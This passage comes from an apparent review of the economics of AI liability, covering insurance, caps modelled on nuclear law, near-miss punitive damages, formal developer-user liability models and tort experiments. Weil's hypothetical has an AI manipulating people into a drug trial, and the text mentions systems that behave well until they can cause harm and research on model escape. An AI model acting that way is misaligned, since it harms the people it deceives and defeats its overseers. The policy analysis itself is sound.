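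The developer would not buy this cover voluntarily, because taking both precautions and insuring fully would cost it $13 million, compared with $8 million for doing neither. Shavell gives the example of a person with $10,000 who buys $100,000 of liability insurance. Most of the premium pays for $90,000 of losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

If the insurer cannot observe the developer's care, however, insurance creates moral hazard, which means people take less care because someone else will pay for the loss. The premium would be $20 million whatever the developer did, so the developer would take neither precaution. That changes nothing for the company with $40 million. But a developer with $60 million has enough at stake to take both precautions without insurance, so compulsory full cover would raise the social cost from $13 million to $20 million. Shavell points out that in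 such cases it can be better to forbid liability insurance than to require it.

Even this kind of insurance would discourage excessive releases, since a developer would not pay a $20 million premium for a release worth $10 million. Trout expects something similar with AI, because insurers can charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale or in more dangerous sectors, even if they cannot judge how risky one company's technology is.

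An insurer that saw only the visible precaution would produce the same result as a negligence court. It would charge $12 million with the tests and $20 million without them, so the developer would run the tests and skip the hidden precaution. But unlike a court, an insurer can inspect the company and talk to its engineers before anything goes wrong, then raise the price or refuse cover without having to prove its suspicions to a judge. The premium can therefore reflect care that the insurer can observe but that could not be proved in court.

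Whether insurers would go to this trouble is uncertain. In Trout's model, insurance reduces harm overall when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard. Trout argues that insurers try hardest when they have a few large policies and a lot to lose, and that mutual insurers, which are owned by their policyholders, do better than others. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear power plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants, and sets premiums partly on what the inspectors find. Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent, and Trout cites research by Schwarcz and Wolff finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information, which reduced clients' liability but increased the risk of harm.

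That danger is one reason Trout thinks insurance works better with strict liability. Under negligence, an insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by helping its client look careful. If one insurer covered the whole industry, it might avoid funding safety research, because better methods would raise the standard its clients had to meet. Under strict liability, an insurer gains much less from hiding evidence of carelessness. When developers might be unable to pay for the harm they cause, negligence may therefore work better if they are uninsured, and strict liability if they have to carry insurance.

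Trout's preferred mandate would apply only to the few frontier developers and to named catastrophic risks, and would require cover of around $2 billion or more. A company could not insure itself through a subsidiary, since the subsidiary would have little reason to be strict with its parent. Insurers told Trout that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars might cost 6–10% of the insured amount each year, and Trout expects that nobody would offer cover much above $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make existing insurers provide joint cover if the developers did not.

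The premium on $2 billion of cover would not by itself change the choice made by Ramakrishnan's developer. Even if the insurer could fully observe safety investment, only $7 billion would be at stake in an accident, and the advanced regime requires $8 billion under strict liability. Another $1 billion of cover would bring the total to that amount. But even $20 billion of cover would bring the total to only $25 billion, well short of the $37.5 billion needed for the comprehensive regime. The insurer could still get the developer to adopt that regime by refusing to cover it with anything less, provided the insurer could tell which regime the developer had adopted.

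### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover the plants. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability for accidents. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposed a similar arrangement for events in which AI causes a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable up to a cap and would have to carry insurance. Liability would also be exclusive to the developer, which would reduce litigation and the total risk that insurers bear.

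Trout argues that capping liability can improve safety. A developer's assets already limit what it can pay, so a higher cap backed by insurance is an improvement. Premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and a cap far above $200 billion would be unlikely to produce any more care. In the example, a developer able to pay $40 billion, a fifth of the harm, would still choose the comprehensive regime if the law capped liability at that amount.

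Together, Ramakrishnan's developer and the commercial insurance market would fall about $15 billion short of covering the $40 billion. Trout suggests that the government could cover risks that insurers won't, but the moral hazard would return if the government didn't charge premiums that depend on the developer's care.

Weil objects in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims, not to prevent catastrophes. Weil also argues that nuclear regulators know how to make a power plant safe, while no comparable set of rules exists for AI. The second objection is stronger because the nuclear industry's insurers had engineers who knew what to look for. The first has less force if the cap is well above what developers could otherwise pay, since such a cap does little harm.

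### Damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted this. A more capable system with the same fault might have waited for a chance to do something much worse.

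Suppose that 100 such near misses occur for every $200 billion catastrophe. Each should then carry $2 billion in punitive damages, which a developer with $5 billion can pay. If only 10 occur, each award would have to be $20 billion, and the developer is judgment-proof again. The scheme works in full only if there are at least 40 near misses per catastrophe. Weil makes the same point by comparing harms to the largest one a company could insure. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times as large as that, but with 10 they probably cannot motivate developers to prevent the most extreme harms. The developer might also have to pay the damages itself, since some jurisdictions do not allow insurance against punitive damages.

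The proposal does not require a court to judge hidden care, which is a considerable advantage. But the court has to estimate how likely a much larger disaster was and how bad it would have been, and Weil accepts that researchers still need to develop methods for this. The developer could also reduce its damages by making near misses rarer or less noticeable without making a catastrophe any less likely. A system that behaves well until it has a real opportunity to cause harm would produce no near misses, and Weil describes this kind of system as the more dangerous one. If warnings turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring official approval of new models, as the United States does for drugs.

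### Regulation before the accident

Shavell's 1984 comparison of liability with safety regulation treats the injurer's ability to pay as one of the main considerations. A regulator can order a precaution and stop a developer that refuses, so it does not need to collect $200 billion. Where fines would be too small to deter a developer, the regulator may need to threaten criminal penalties.

Another possibility is a tax equal to expected harm. In Shavell's example, a firm with $100,000 risks a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. It could not pay the damages, but it could pay a $10,000 tax. The same approach would work for Ramakrishnan's developer, whose tax would be $4 billion with no safeguards, $2 billion with the basic regime, $1 billion with the advanced one and $200 million with the comprehensive one. The developer can afford any of these taxes. Its cheapest choice is the comprehensive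 regime, at $400 million for the tax and safeguards combined, and no liability rule led it to choose that regime.

Regulation and the tax both require officials to estimate in advance how much each regime reduces the risk and to see which one the developer is running. Liability also costs less to administer when accidents are rare.

Weil adds that experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. A regulator has to settle that disagreement before it can write rules or approve a model, and may be far too strict or far too lenient. Under liability, developers pay more if the technology turns out to be more harmful, so nobody has to agree on the danger beforehand. This argument is good when developers can pay for the harm. For larger accidents, the disagreement may not be settled until a catastrophe has already bankrupted the developer.

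Ramakrishnan does not think either liability rule is enough, partly because the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from studying their models' risks or publishing what they find. Ramakrishnan therefore wants the government or neutral outside experts to have the power to ensure that developers study and reduce these risks. Inspectors could still miss some of the care a developer takes, but they could question staff and test safeguards during development, which a court cannot do years later.

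## Formal models written for AI developers

The accident model so far has a single injurer. With AI, both the developer that built the system and the user who relied on it could often have prevented the harm. Most of the economic models written for AI are about which of them should pay, not whether the developer should avoid paying if it was careful. Who pays still matters for hidden safety spending, because a developer that never pays may have no reason to spend money on safety that nobody else can see.

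### A doctor, a developer and a hallucination

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) presents the most detailed of these models, in which an expert takes advice from an AI system. Suppose the expert is a doctor choosing between an operation and a safe, established drug. The drug's value to the doctor is set at zero. The operation is worth V to the doctor, but with probability q the patient is unsuited to it and suffers harm H, which is larger than V. The doctor also suffers a loss d from a bad outcome, which covers lost reputation and concern for the patient.

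Before deciding, the doctor can buy a recommendation from the AI system. With probability p, the system's accuracy, the recommendation is based on sound information and is correct. Otherwise it is a hallucination, a confident but baseless answer that is correct half the time. The doctor can pay k to check the recommendation. A check detects a hallucination with probability m and never flags a sound recommendation as a hallucination.

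Everyone knows the baseline accuracy of current technology. The developer can spend more to raise accuracy above the baseline, but its customer, the doctor, sees neither the spending nor the resulting accuracy. The court cannot see the spending either, and the model's main results depend on it being hidden from both.

If the user is liable, the doctor bears all the consequences of the decision, and so makes the right choices about when to use the system, when to check it and when to operate. But the developer invests nothing in improving accuracy, because it pays nothing when a patient is hurt and cannot charge more for accuracy that the doctor cannot see. The doctor expects this and pays only for baseline accuracy. If the doctor could see the accuracy, the developer could charge for improving it, and user liability would lead both to make the best choices.

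If the developer is liable whenever a doctor follows a mistaken recommendation to operate, it invests in accuracy until the cost of a little more equals the damages saved. Those savings are qH/2 per unit of accuracy if doctors do not check the recommendation and (1 − m)qH/2 if they do. Accuracy is still below the best level, because the developer ignores the doctor's own gain from better advice. The doctor also has less reason to check, since the developer will compensate the patient.

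De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 30%, m = 80% and k = 0.2, in arbitrary units. With these values and the paper's assumed cost of improving accuracy, the formulas give the results below. The gain to society is the combined gain of the developer and the doctor after they compensate patients in full.

| Baseline accuracy | Who is liable | Accuracy after investment | Does the doctor check? | Chance of harm | Gain to society |
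|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | User | 40% | Yes | 1.8% | 0.81 |
| 40% | Developer | 55% | No | 6.7% | 0.60 |
| 80% | User | 80% | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |
| 90% | User | 90% | No | 1.5% | 2.36 |
| 90% | Developer | 98% | No | 0.3% | 2.60 |

When the technology is poor, the doctor's checking is worth more than the developer's investment, so the user should be liable. At a baseline of 90%, checking is no longer worthwhile under either rule, and developer liability is better because it still leads the developer to invest. In this example, the better rule changes at a baseline of about 65%. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally that user liability can be better only where it leads to worthwhile checking, and that developer liability is always better once the technology is good enough. The law might therefore have to change as AI improves.

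At 80%, developer liability is the better rule even though patients are harmed more than twice as often under it. This is because checking costs money and leads the doctor to discard some correct recommendations, while in the model a compensated patient is no worse off. Anyone who doubts that money makes up for a botched operation would keep the user liable for longer.

These results apply to operations too risky to attempt without a favourable recommendation. If an operation is worth attempting even without one, the user makes the same choices under both rules, and developer liability is always better because only that rule leads the developer to invest.

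A doctor with a lot of reputation to lose may avoid a useful system when the developer is liable, knowing they will be tempted to skip the check. Better checking can also lower the system's accuracy. With m at 80%, a liable developer that expects doctors to check has only a fifth as much reason to improve accuracy, and may settle for an inefficiently low level. *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI* (Mao, Huang and Shen, 2026) also finds that the best level of liability in its model can rise before it falls as AI becomes more accurate.

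### Making the developer pay only if the user checked

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a conditional rule, under which the user is liable unless they checked the recommendation, in which case the developer is liable. With a baseline of 40%, the doctor then checks and the developer raises accuracy to 43%, because it must pay for the hallucinations that the doctor misses. The gain to society is 0.90, more than under either simple rule.

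This negligence test applies only to the user. If the user passes it, the developer is strictly liable, and nobody examines how much the developer spent on accuracy. The court has to verify that the user made the check and, in some cases, what the check found.

The example is one of those cases. A doctor who finds a hallucination should choose the drug. But if the developer will compensate the patient, the operation is still worth 4 to the doctor, while the expected loss of reputation is only 1.2. A doctor who could conceal the result of the check would run it, ignore the result and operate. The check would then cost 0.2 and only pass liability to the developer, and the gain to society would fall to 0.48, less than under either simple rule. Doctors with enough reputation at stake would not operate after finding a hallucination, so for them the court only needs to verify that they ran the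 check.

Where courts can verify that users checked, De Chiara and colleagues find little reason to make users liable in every case. Doing so can be best only if checking is worthwhile, the technology is moderately accurate, users have little reputation to lose and the result of a check cannot be proved. They concede that courts may find it impossible or too expensive to get the evidence needed for a rule that bases liability on whether users checked.

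The developer may also control that evidence. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes dividing liability according to how a person and an AI system worked together, which requires courts to be able to reconstruct the interaction. It does not treat missing evidence as neutral when the developer or the deploying company controlled the logs. Under the conditional rule, a developer gains if its customers' checks leave no record. A court could remove that advantage by presuming that the customer checked whenever the developer failed to keep a log.

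The rule has another problem once the technology is very good. In the example, doctors who expect accuracy above about 93% stop checking, because they would rather accept the small remaining liability than check. The developer then never pays and has no reason to invest. At a baseline of 80%, doctors still check, but more than is worthwhile. The gain is 2.10, compared with 2.19 under plain developer liability. Courts could drop the duty to check at the right moment, but they would have to recognise when that moment had come.

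Splitting the damages in fixed shares is much easier for a court, which would not have to judge anyone's care. A larger share for the user encourages the user to check but weakens the developer's incentive to invest. With a baseline accuracy of 40%, if the doctor paid 60% of the damages and the developer paid 40%, the doctor would still check and the developer would raise accuracy to 41%. The gain would be 0.85, more than if either party paid everything.

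Actual laws may divide liability differently. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a 2026 Colorado law divides liability between developers and deployers by relative fault in discrimination cases where an automated system materially influenced an important decision. To apply it, a court must decide how careless the developer was, which is again a problem if the court cannot observe safety investment.

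### Manufacturer residual liability for robots

*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) proposes a similar arrangement, called manufacturer residual liability, for accidents caused by a robot's decisions. A careless user pays for the accident, and a careless victim bears their own loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot was defective.

In their model, the manufacturer spends r on research, and expected harm is

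(wz/r) × p(x, y) × L.

The variables w and z are the activity levels of the user and the victim, x and y are their levels of care, p is the part of the accident risk that depends on their care, and L is the loss. The manufacturer pays for research only once, and that research reduces the risk from every use of the robot.

Suppose that when users and victims are careful, expected harm is 100/r, where r is the manufacturer's research spending and both amounts are in millions of dollars. Spending $5 million on research leaves $20 million of expected harm, for a total of $25 million. Spending $10 million leaves $10 million, for a total of $20 million, and spending $20 million leaves $5 million, for a total of $25 million. A manufacturer that pays for the remaining accidents chooses to spend $10 million, which is also best for society.

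A manufacturer of dangerous robots expects to pay more damages and has to charge more, so in a competitive market the safest design is also the cheapest. Buyers can therefore choose it by price without knowing how safe it is. Careful users still use their robots too much, just as careful developers release too many models under negligence. The manufacturer can correct this overuse by charging for each mile or operation, if the robot records its use.

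Guerra and colleagues assume that courts can judge the care of users and victims but not the manufacturer's research, because courts have no direct information about how much safer a robot could have been. They therefore apply the hidden-care argument to that research. They briefly consider reversing the roles, with users strictly liable unless the manufacturer was careless, but doubt that the threat of liability would be enough to make manufacturers improve their designs. They reject this alternative without modelling it formally. Under the rule they do model, liability doesn't depend on whether the manufacturer was careful.

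Courts also weaken the manufacturer's incentive to do safety research if they blame users too readily. If they blamed careless users for three-quarters of accidents, the manufacturer would expect to pay only 25/r and would spend $5 million on research instead of $10 million. A manufacturer might find it cheaper to give users a long list of instructions that they are bound to break than to make the robot safer.

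When no human has any control over the robot, the analysis no longer includes a user, and the rule becomes ordinary strict liability with a defence if the victim was careless. The PyPI break-in was close to this case because Anthropic was testing its own model, so there was no separate customer whose carelessness could have excused the company.

### Liability passed on in access fees

Many AI accidents happen in products that businesses build on a developer's model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one model provider serving several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety. Each firm then negotiates an access fee, decides how much safety training of its own to add, and competes for customers.

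In the basic version, only the firms bear the cost of accidents. The provider still spends money on safety because firms will pay more for a safer model. It may spend less than would be best for the industry as a whole, since it can negotiate for only part of the benefit.

Tsoy then makes the provider liable too, which has two opposing effects on safety spending. The provider gains more from safety spending because it prevents accidents the provider would now have to pay for. But the provider must also pay for accidents that no amount of training would prevent, which makes the business less profitable and reduces what everyone can gain from investing in it.

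In the model, safety investment rises and falls with the product of two numbers: the market's profitability after unavoidable costs, and the accident costs that safety spending can reduce. Suppose these start at 0.8 and 0.02, for a product of 0.016. If new liability adds 0.01 to the reducible costs and 0.08 to the unavoidable ones, the product becomes 0.72 × 0.03, or about 0.022, and investment rises. If the unavoidable costs rise by 0.4 instead, the product becomes 0.4 × 0.03, or 0.012, and investment falls. In this example, liability reduces investment only if the added cost of unavoidable accidents exceeds a third of the market's profitability. That seems unlikely for a travel chatbot, but it might happen in a business with thin margins and frequent, expensive errors.

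Both effects come from new liability. If the law only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, investment and profits stay the same. The provider raises its access fees, and the firms can afford the increase because they pay less for accidents.

De Chiara and colleagues find that moving liability from user to developer can change how much the developer invests, while Tsoy finds that dividing liability differently changes only the fees. The results differ mainly because Tsoy's customers are firms that know how much the provider has spent on safety before they negotiate, so the fee can reward that spending. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the customer is a doctor who does not know what the developer has spent, so the price cannot reward it. When accuracy is public, they also find that user liability produces the right investment, which is consistent with Tsoy's result.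 Independent testing could therefore make the choice of who is liable less important, even if the test results were never good enough to prove carelessness in court.

Companies can also shift liability by contract, however the law assigns it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, claims in a model bill that frontier developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to businesses with limited ability to test or safeguard the underlying AI model. Such a contract would be harmless under Tsoy's assumptions, but under De Chiara and colleagues' assumptions it would remove the developer's reason to invest in accuracy. The institute's description of the customers fits De Chiara and colleagues' assumptions better, because a business that can hardly test an AI model cannot reward the developer for making it safer.

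Some contracts instead move liability from the customer to the developer. Microsoft promised to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to preventing infringement, because it would pay the damages.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that accident costs are small compared with the firms' business. The result that liability passes harmlessly into fees therefore offers little guidance about a developer that could not pay for the harm. The model also has no negligence rule; whoever is liable pays for accidents regardless of care.

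### How much control to give the system

Developers also decide how much control to leave with people. *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) models a firm that sells a partly autonomous product, such as a self-driving car, and chooses how much safety research to do and how autonomous to make the product. The product can cause ordinary accidents and, rarely, harm so large that making the firm pay in full is impractical. The firm therefore tends to make the product too autonomous.

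Chen and Hua find that the law can improve outcomes by making the firm pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents. As a hypothetical example, suppose that greater autonomy would earn the firm $8 million but add $4 million of expected harm from ordinary accidents and $6 million from extreme ones, and that the firm would pay nothing for the extreme ones. If damages for ordinary accidents equaled the harm, the firm would gain $4 million from the change while society lost $2 million. If those damages were two and a half times the harm, the firm would expect to pay $10 million and would leave people in control. They also find that higher damages can be worthwhile even if they lead the firm to do less safety research.

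The method works because autonomy increases both kinds of risk. Suppose instead that the firm could spend $1 million on research that cut the expected harm from extreme accidents from $6 million to $2 million but had no effect on ordinary ones. The firm would save nothing in damages, however large the multiplier, so it would not do the research. In the version of the paper in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua likewise find that liability can produce efficient results when research reduces AI's general risk, but not when it targets extreme risk, where regulation can do better. Research on preventing a model from escaping its developer's control may fall into the extreme-risk category if it does little to reduce everyday errors.

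This is a model of how much the firm should pay for harm. It does not compare strict liability with negligence.

### Models that include negligence for the developer

*Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy, 2025) compares strict liability and negligence for the producer of a medical AI system and the doctor using it, both of whom can take care. Chopard and Musy find that strict liability for the producer combined with negligence for the doctor leads to efficient care. Guerra and colleagues reach much the same combination, and the European Parliament favoured it in a proposed directive that the EU has since withdrawn.

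Chopard and Musy find that making the doctor alone fully liable can also be efficient. De Chiara and colleagues get that result only when the doctor can see how accurate the system is, so the result may not apply when customers cannot see the developer's safety work.

No model published in 2026 appears to compare strict liability with negligence where the central problem is that courts cannot see the developer's own safety work. The closest is *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026), which models AI systems that act as doctors. Courts in the model see only the medical record, which includes the system's inputs, logs, warnings, prescriptions and the patient's outcome. If courts can use the record to distinguish the system's errors from the natural course of the disease and from the patient's failure to follow instructions, making the developer pay for the system's errors gives everyone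 the right incentives.

If the record is too vague for that, there may be no ideal rule. Suppose a patient gets worse after either getting the wrong prescription or not taking the right one, and the court can't tell which. Making the developer pay gives it a reason to prescribe well, but it also protects patients from the consequences of not taking their medicine. Chan finds that, depending on the record, the best rule may be strict liability, negligence, no liability at all, or a safe harbour, which protects a developer that has followed specified steps.

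Strict liability has a drawback here because the patient's conduct is hidden. The same could be true when someone follows a chatbot's medical advice, since few records would show what precautions they took.

Chan also studies developers that design their systems, including what those systems record, with future lawsuits in mind. A developer that chooses what its system logs can lower the chance that a court detects a missing precaution. The running example treated that chance as fixed.

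## Laboratory experiments and field data on liability and precaution

The models assume that whoever might cause an accident calculates the expected cost of each option and picks the lowest. Economists have tested this mostly on students playing for a few euros. In a laboratory, experimenters can see exactly how much care each player takes, which outsiders can rarely do with a company. They can also change the liability rule while keeping everything else the same.

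### When the court sees all care

*Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) compared no liability, strict liability and negligence in an experiment in Jena, Germany. It recruited 192 undergraduates, of whom 180 earned the right to play by doing sums. Each player started with 40 units of experimental money, worth about €6.70, and had an anonymous partner who would lose 30 or 50 units in an accident. In each of five periods, an accident had a 5% chance of happening, and the player could pay 1 unit to cut the chance to 1%. The game then restarted for another five periods. Everyone made decisions as the possible injurer and found out only afterwards whether they had been the injurer or the victim.

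If players care only about their own money, nobody should pay for safety without liability, and everybody should pay under either rule.

| | No liability | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of decisions in which players paid for safety | 50% | 66% | 70% |
| Players who almost never paid | 27% | 8% | 10% |
| Players who almost always paid | 20% | 37% | 43% |

Strict liability and negligence both made players more careful, but by only 16 to 20 percentage points. The difference between the two rules is small enough to be due to chance.

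Concern for other people probably explains much of the care that players took without liability. Without liability, players who later described themselves as more selfish paid for safety less often. Under the liability rules, selfishness made no clear difference, so liability seems to have worked mainly by changing the behavior of selfish players. The sums were also tiny. When the possible loss was 30 units, a strictly liable player gained an average of about three euro cents per period by paying for safety, and a player under negligence gained about eight.

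Angelova and colleagues describe the injurer's safety investment as unobservable to the authorities, but under negligence the computer always based the payout after an accident on whether the player had actually paid for safety in that period. In the notation used earlier, q was 100% and e was zero. The experiment therefore shows that the two rules perform about equally well when the court eventually learns whether the injurer invested in safety, but it does not show what happens when the court never learns this.

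An earlier experiment found a difference between the rules even with a well-informed court. Lewis Kornhauser and Andrew Schotter (1990) had players choose how much to spend on reducing the probability of an accident, under either strict liability or negligence. According to McAdams (1998), strictly liable players took too much care at first and too little later, while negligence produced care closer to the optimal level. Angelova and colleagues add that behaviour under negligence was very stable over 35 periods when the standard was at the optimal level or slightly above it.

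Several differences between the two designs might explain the disagreement. Kornhauser and Schotter's players used money the experimenters had given them, and an accident hurt no other participant. They could also choose among many levels of care, whereas the players in Jena could only pay or not pay. With many levels to choose from, a strictly liable player has to work out the best one, while a player under negligence can simply meet the standard.

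An experiment supports this last explanation. In *Self-Insurance And Liability Insurance Under Ambiguity*, Pannequin and Ropaul analyzed 2,928 decisions by 122 participants near Paris in 2015. Each participant received 10,000 units, worth €10, and could spend up to 1,000 of them on reducing the damage from a possible accident. The best amount was 400. Under negligence, a participant who spent at least 400 owed nothing. All the participants played under both strict liability and negligence, with and without the chance to buy liability insurance. They sometimes knew that the accident probability was 10%, and sometimes knew only that it was 0%, 10% or 20%.

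In all four situations, most choices were exactly 400 under negligence but differed from 400 under strict liability. The table gives the share of choices above 400.

| Situation | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Known probability, no insurance | 51% | 4% |
| Uncertain probability, no insurance | 69% | 4% |
| Known probability, insurance available | 28% | 2% |
| Uncertain probability, insurance available | 29% | 4% |

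Risk aversion cannot fully explain the excess care under strict liability. Only 11% of participants were risk-averse by the experiment's measure, and risk-neutral participants without insurance also tended to spend too much on care.

The comparison is biased in favour of negligence, because the instructions under that rule labelled 400 as a "critical value", while strictly liable players had to find the same number in a table of costs and losses. A court judging an AI developer would seldom know the equivalent number. Still, the experiment gives a reason to publish good safety standards under either rule, because injurers who bear the full cost of accidents may misjudge how much care is worthwhile.

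Auditing resembles AI safety work in that outsiders find it hard to tell how much effort went into a clean report. In an experiment reported in *An Experimental Investigation of Auditors' Liability*, King and Schwartz (2000) combined strict liability and negligence with two ways of calculating damages. Under strict liability with damages based on out-of-pocket losses, participants playing auditors predicted investors' behaviour best but were least likely to choose the best response to their own predictions. King and Schwartz infer that something other than money influenced them.

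In the French experiment, introducing insurance under strict liability pushed average spending on care from above 400 to below it, and most choices were then too low. In theory, the insurance should have preserved the incentive to take care. Cover cost 10% of the insured amount, so a player who took less care had a larger possible loss and needed to pay more to insure it fully, even though the insurer monitored no one. Compulsory insurance for AI developers might therefore disappoint even if insurers could observe their safety work, although companies would probably compare premiums more carefully than students playing for €10.

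### When victims can hit back

The standard model also omits the possibility that a victim who receives nothing may try to punish the injurer. Mittlaender's *Retaliation, Remedies, and Torts* added this possibility in an experiment with 168 participants in Prague in 2019. The injurer could spend 0 to 40 points on care. An accident happened half the time and cost the victim 80 points if the injurer had spent nothing, 24 if the injurer had spent 20, and nothing if the injurer had spent 40. Spending 20 minimized the total cost and was also the standard of due care under negligence. The victim could then spend up to 30 points on punishment, and each point spent took four from the injurer.

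The participants played once with one partner and then 19 rounds with another.

| Average | No liability | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care, single round | 13.2 | 19.3 | 23.0 |
| Care, repeated rounds | 17.9 | 19.9 | 25.4 |
| Punishment, single round | 10.7 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| Punishment, repeated rounds | 9.0 | 3.1 | 6.8 |

Injurers took almost exactly the right amount of care under strict liability but too much under negligence, apparently to avoid angering a victim who would legally receive no compensation. The difference between the two rules was statistically clear only in the repeated rounds. This is the opposite of the French result, in which strict liability led to too much care.

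In this experiment too, victims saw how much the injurer had spent on care, and they punished careful injurers less. The public can punish an AI developer by cancelling subscriptions or supporting harsher laws, even when a court would clear the developer. But victims cannot take hidden care into account, so a developer worried about retaliation would have most reason to spend on visible precautions, much as it would if it were worried about a negligence court.

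Some victims still punished injurers under strict liability, even though it compensated them in full. Without any liability, the threat of punishment raised care in the repeated rounds to 17.9, close to the best level. Mittlaender regards punishment as an expensive way to deter accidents, because it costs the victim money and destroys more of the injurer's, whereas damages only move money from injurer to victim.

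### When half the injurers escape

The experiment closest to hidden care varied how often the law was enforced. Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet (2019), in *Laws and Norms*, put 196 people in Strasbourg and Québec into changing groups of four. In each round, a player could take a harmless action worth 6 units or a harmful one worth 14, 16, 20 or 22, depending on circumstances that the other players could not see. The harmful action cost each of the other three players 4 units, so it benefited the group only when it was worth more than 18.

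Under strict liability, a player who caused harm paid the full 12 units in compensation. Under negligence, the player paid only if the harmful action was worth 14 or 16, the values at which it was bad for the group. In some sessions the computer always enforced the rule, and in others it did so half the time. When the rule was enforced half the time, expected damages were 6 units, so a selfish player would always choose the harmful action. For example, a harmful action worth 14 would earn 8 on average, compared with 6 for the harmless action.

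The table shows how often players chose the harmful action. The last column, calculated from those rates, gives the group's average loss in units per decision from wrong choices of either kind.

| Rule and enforcement | Worth 14 | Worth 16 | Worth 20 | Worth 22 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, always enforced | 10% | 18% | 83% | 91% | 0.36 |
| Negligence, always enforced | 15% | 15% | 94% | 97% | 0.29 |
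| Strict liability, half enforced | 42% | 64% | 84% | 97% | 0.85 |
| Negligence, half enforced | 54% | 75% | 99% | 99% | 0.93 |

With no law, players chose the harmful action 88% of the time when it was worth 14 and 97% of the time when it was worth 16. Even a weakly enforced rule therefore prevented a good deal of harm. Strict liability prevented more harm than negligence, but it also deterred some players from actions that would have benefited the group. These two effects nearly cancel out, so the average losses under the two half-enforced rules are close.

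In that comparison, both rules are equally hard to enforce. Hidden care makes only negligence harder to enforce, as long as victims can still prove who caused the harm. A better comparison for that case is strict liability that courts always enforce with negligence that they enforce half the time. On this comparison, players chose a harmful action worth 14 in 10% of cases under strict liability and 54% under negligence, and the average loss was 0.36 units under strict liability and 0.93 under negligence. This agrees with the prediction that strict liability does better when courts often miss carelessness. Deffains and colleagues did not make this comparison, and it rests on only two sessions of 20 people under each rule.

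The same table also covers the opposite case, in which carelessness is easy to prove but victims can trace only half of their injuries to whoever caused them. The average loss is 0.29 when negligence is always enforced and 0.85 when strict liability is enforced half the time, which favours negligence. These players behaved broadly as the running example predicts, because the better rule was the one whose facts a court could establish more often.

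The experiment differs from the problem of hidden care in other ways too. The harmful action always caused harm, and choosing it was more like deciding whether to release a model than deciding how thoroughly to test it. The computer also never found a blameless player negligent, so the experiment did not test the effect of wrongful findings.

### Why people obey weak rules

With half enforcement, selfish players would have chosen the harmful action every time, but many held back. At that level of enforcement, a harmful action worth 14 units gained the player 2 units on average and left the others with 6 units of uncompensated loss, so a player who gave those losses a weight of more than a third would refrain. Deffains and colleagues estimated that players gave others' uncompensated losses a weight of 28% with no law, 37% under negligence and 50% under strict liability.

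So strict liability may have influenced players' sense of what was right as well as their expected earnings. The evidence that the two rules differ is fragile, though. When the analysis allowed for lasting differences between individuals, the weights became 57% under strict liability and 53% under negligence, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both remained well above the weight with no law.

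Negligence has a moral effect, because a court that finds someone negligent also blames them. In *Unpacking Negligence Liability*, Eisenberg and Engel tried to separate this from the effect of paying damages. As Deffains and colleagues summarize the findings, people took more care when a rule stated how they should behave, more still when they could receive formal blame, and the most when they might have to pay. The first two effects appeared even when there was no human victim. An earlier experiment by Eisenberg and Engel found that liability too unlikely to deter a selfish person still had some effect, which depended on its certainty and severity.

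A court can blame a developer only for a lapse it can identify. Negligence liability would therefore put little moral or financial pressure on developers to take precautions that courts cannot observe, unless employees treat the legal duty as binding even when nobody can check. Some engineers surely do, but experiments in which students play with their own small winnings cannot show whether a company under competitive pressure gives its engineers time to act on that duty.

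Players in Deffains and colleagues' experiment could also express disapproval of each other, and they directed it at people they believed had caused harm, whether or not the harm was worthwhile for the group. Players who had fully compensated their victims received about as much disapproval as those who caused harm when no law applied. If the public reacts to AI accidents the same way, an accident will damage a developer's reputation regardless of how careful the developer was. That would give the developer some of the incentive that strict liability provides, including the incentive to take precautions that nobody else can see.

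### How jurors apply the negligence standard

In these experiments the computer applied the rule exactly as written, but jurors may not do so. Kugler, Solan and Darley ran four studies of how people assign responsibility for accidents between strangers. In some situations, a substantial share of participants held people liable even though they had not been negligent. Kadous (2000), in *The effects of audit quality and consequence severity on juror evaluations*, found that the consequences of a failed audit can affect the standard of care jurors expect of the auditor.

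Jurors like these would make negligence work more like strict liability. If they held the developer in the running example liable after most accidents, despite having no useful evidence about the hidden precaution, the developer would take the precaution, as it would under strict liability. Jurors who disregard the legal standard could therefore improve hidden care, but they would also make careful developers pay for many accidents.

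### Limited assets and unknown probabilities

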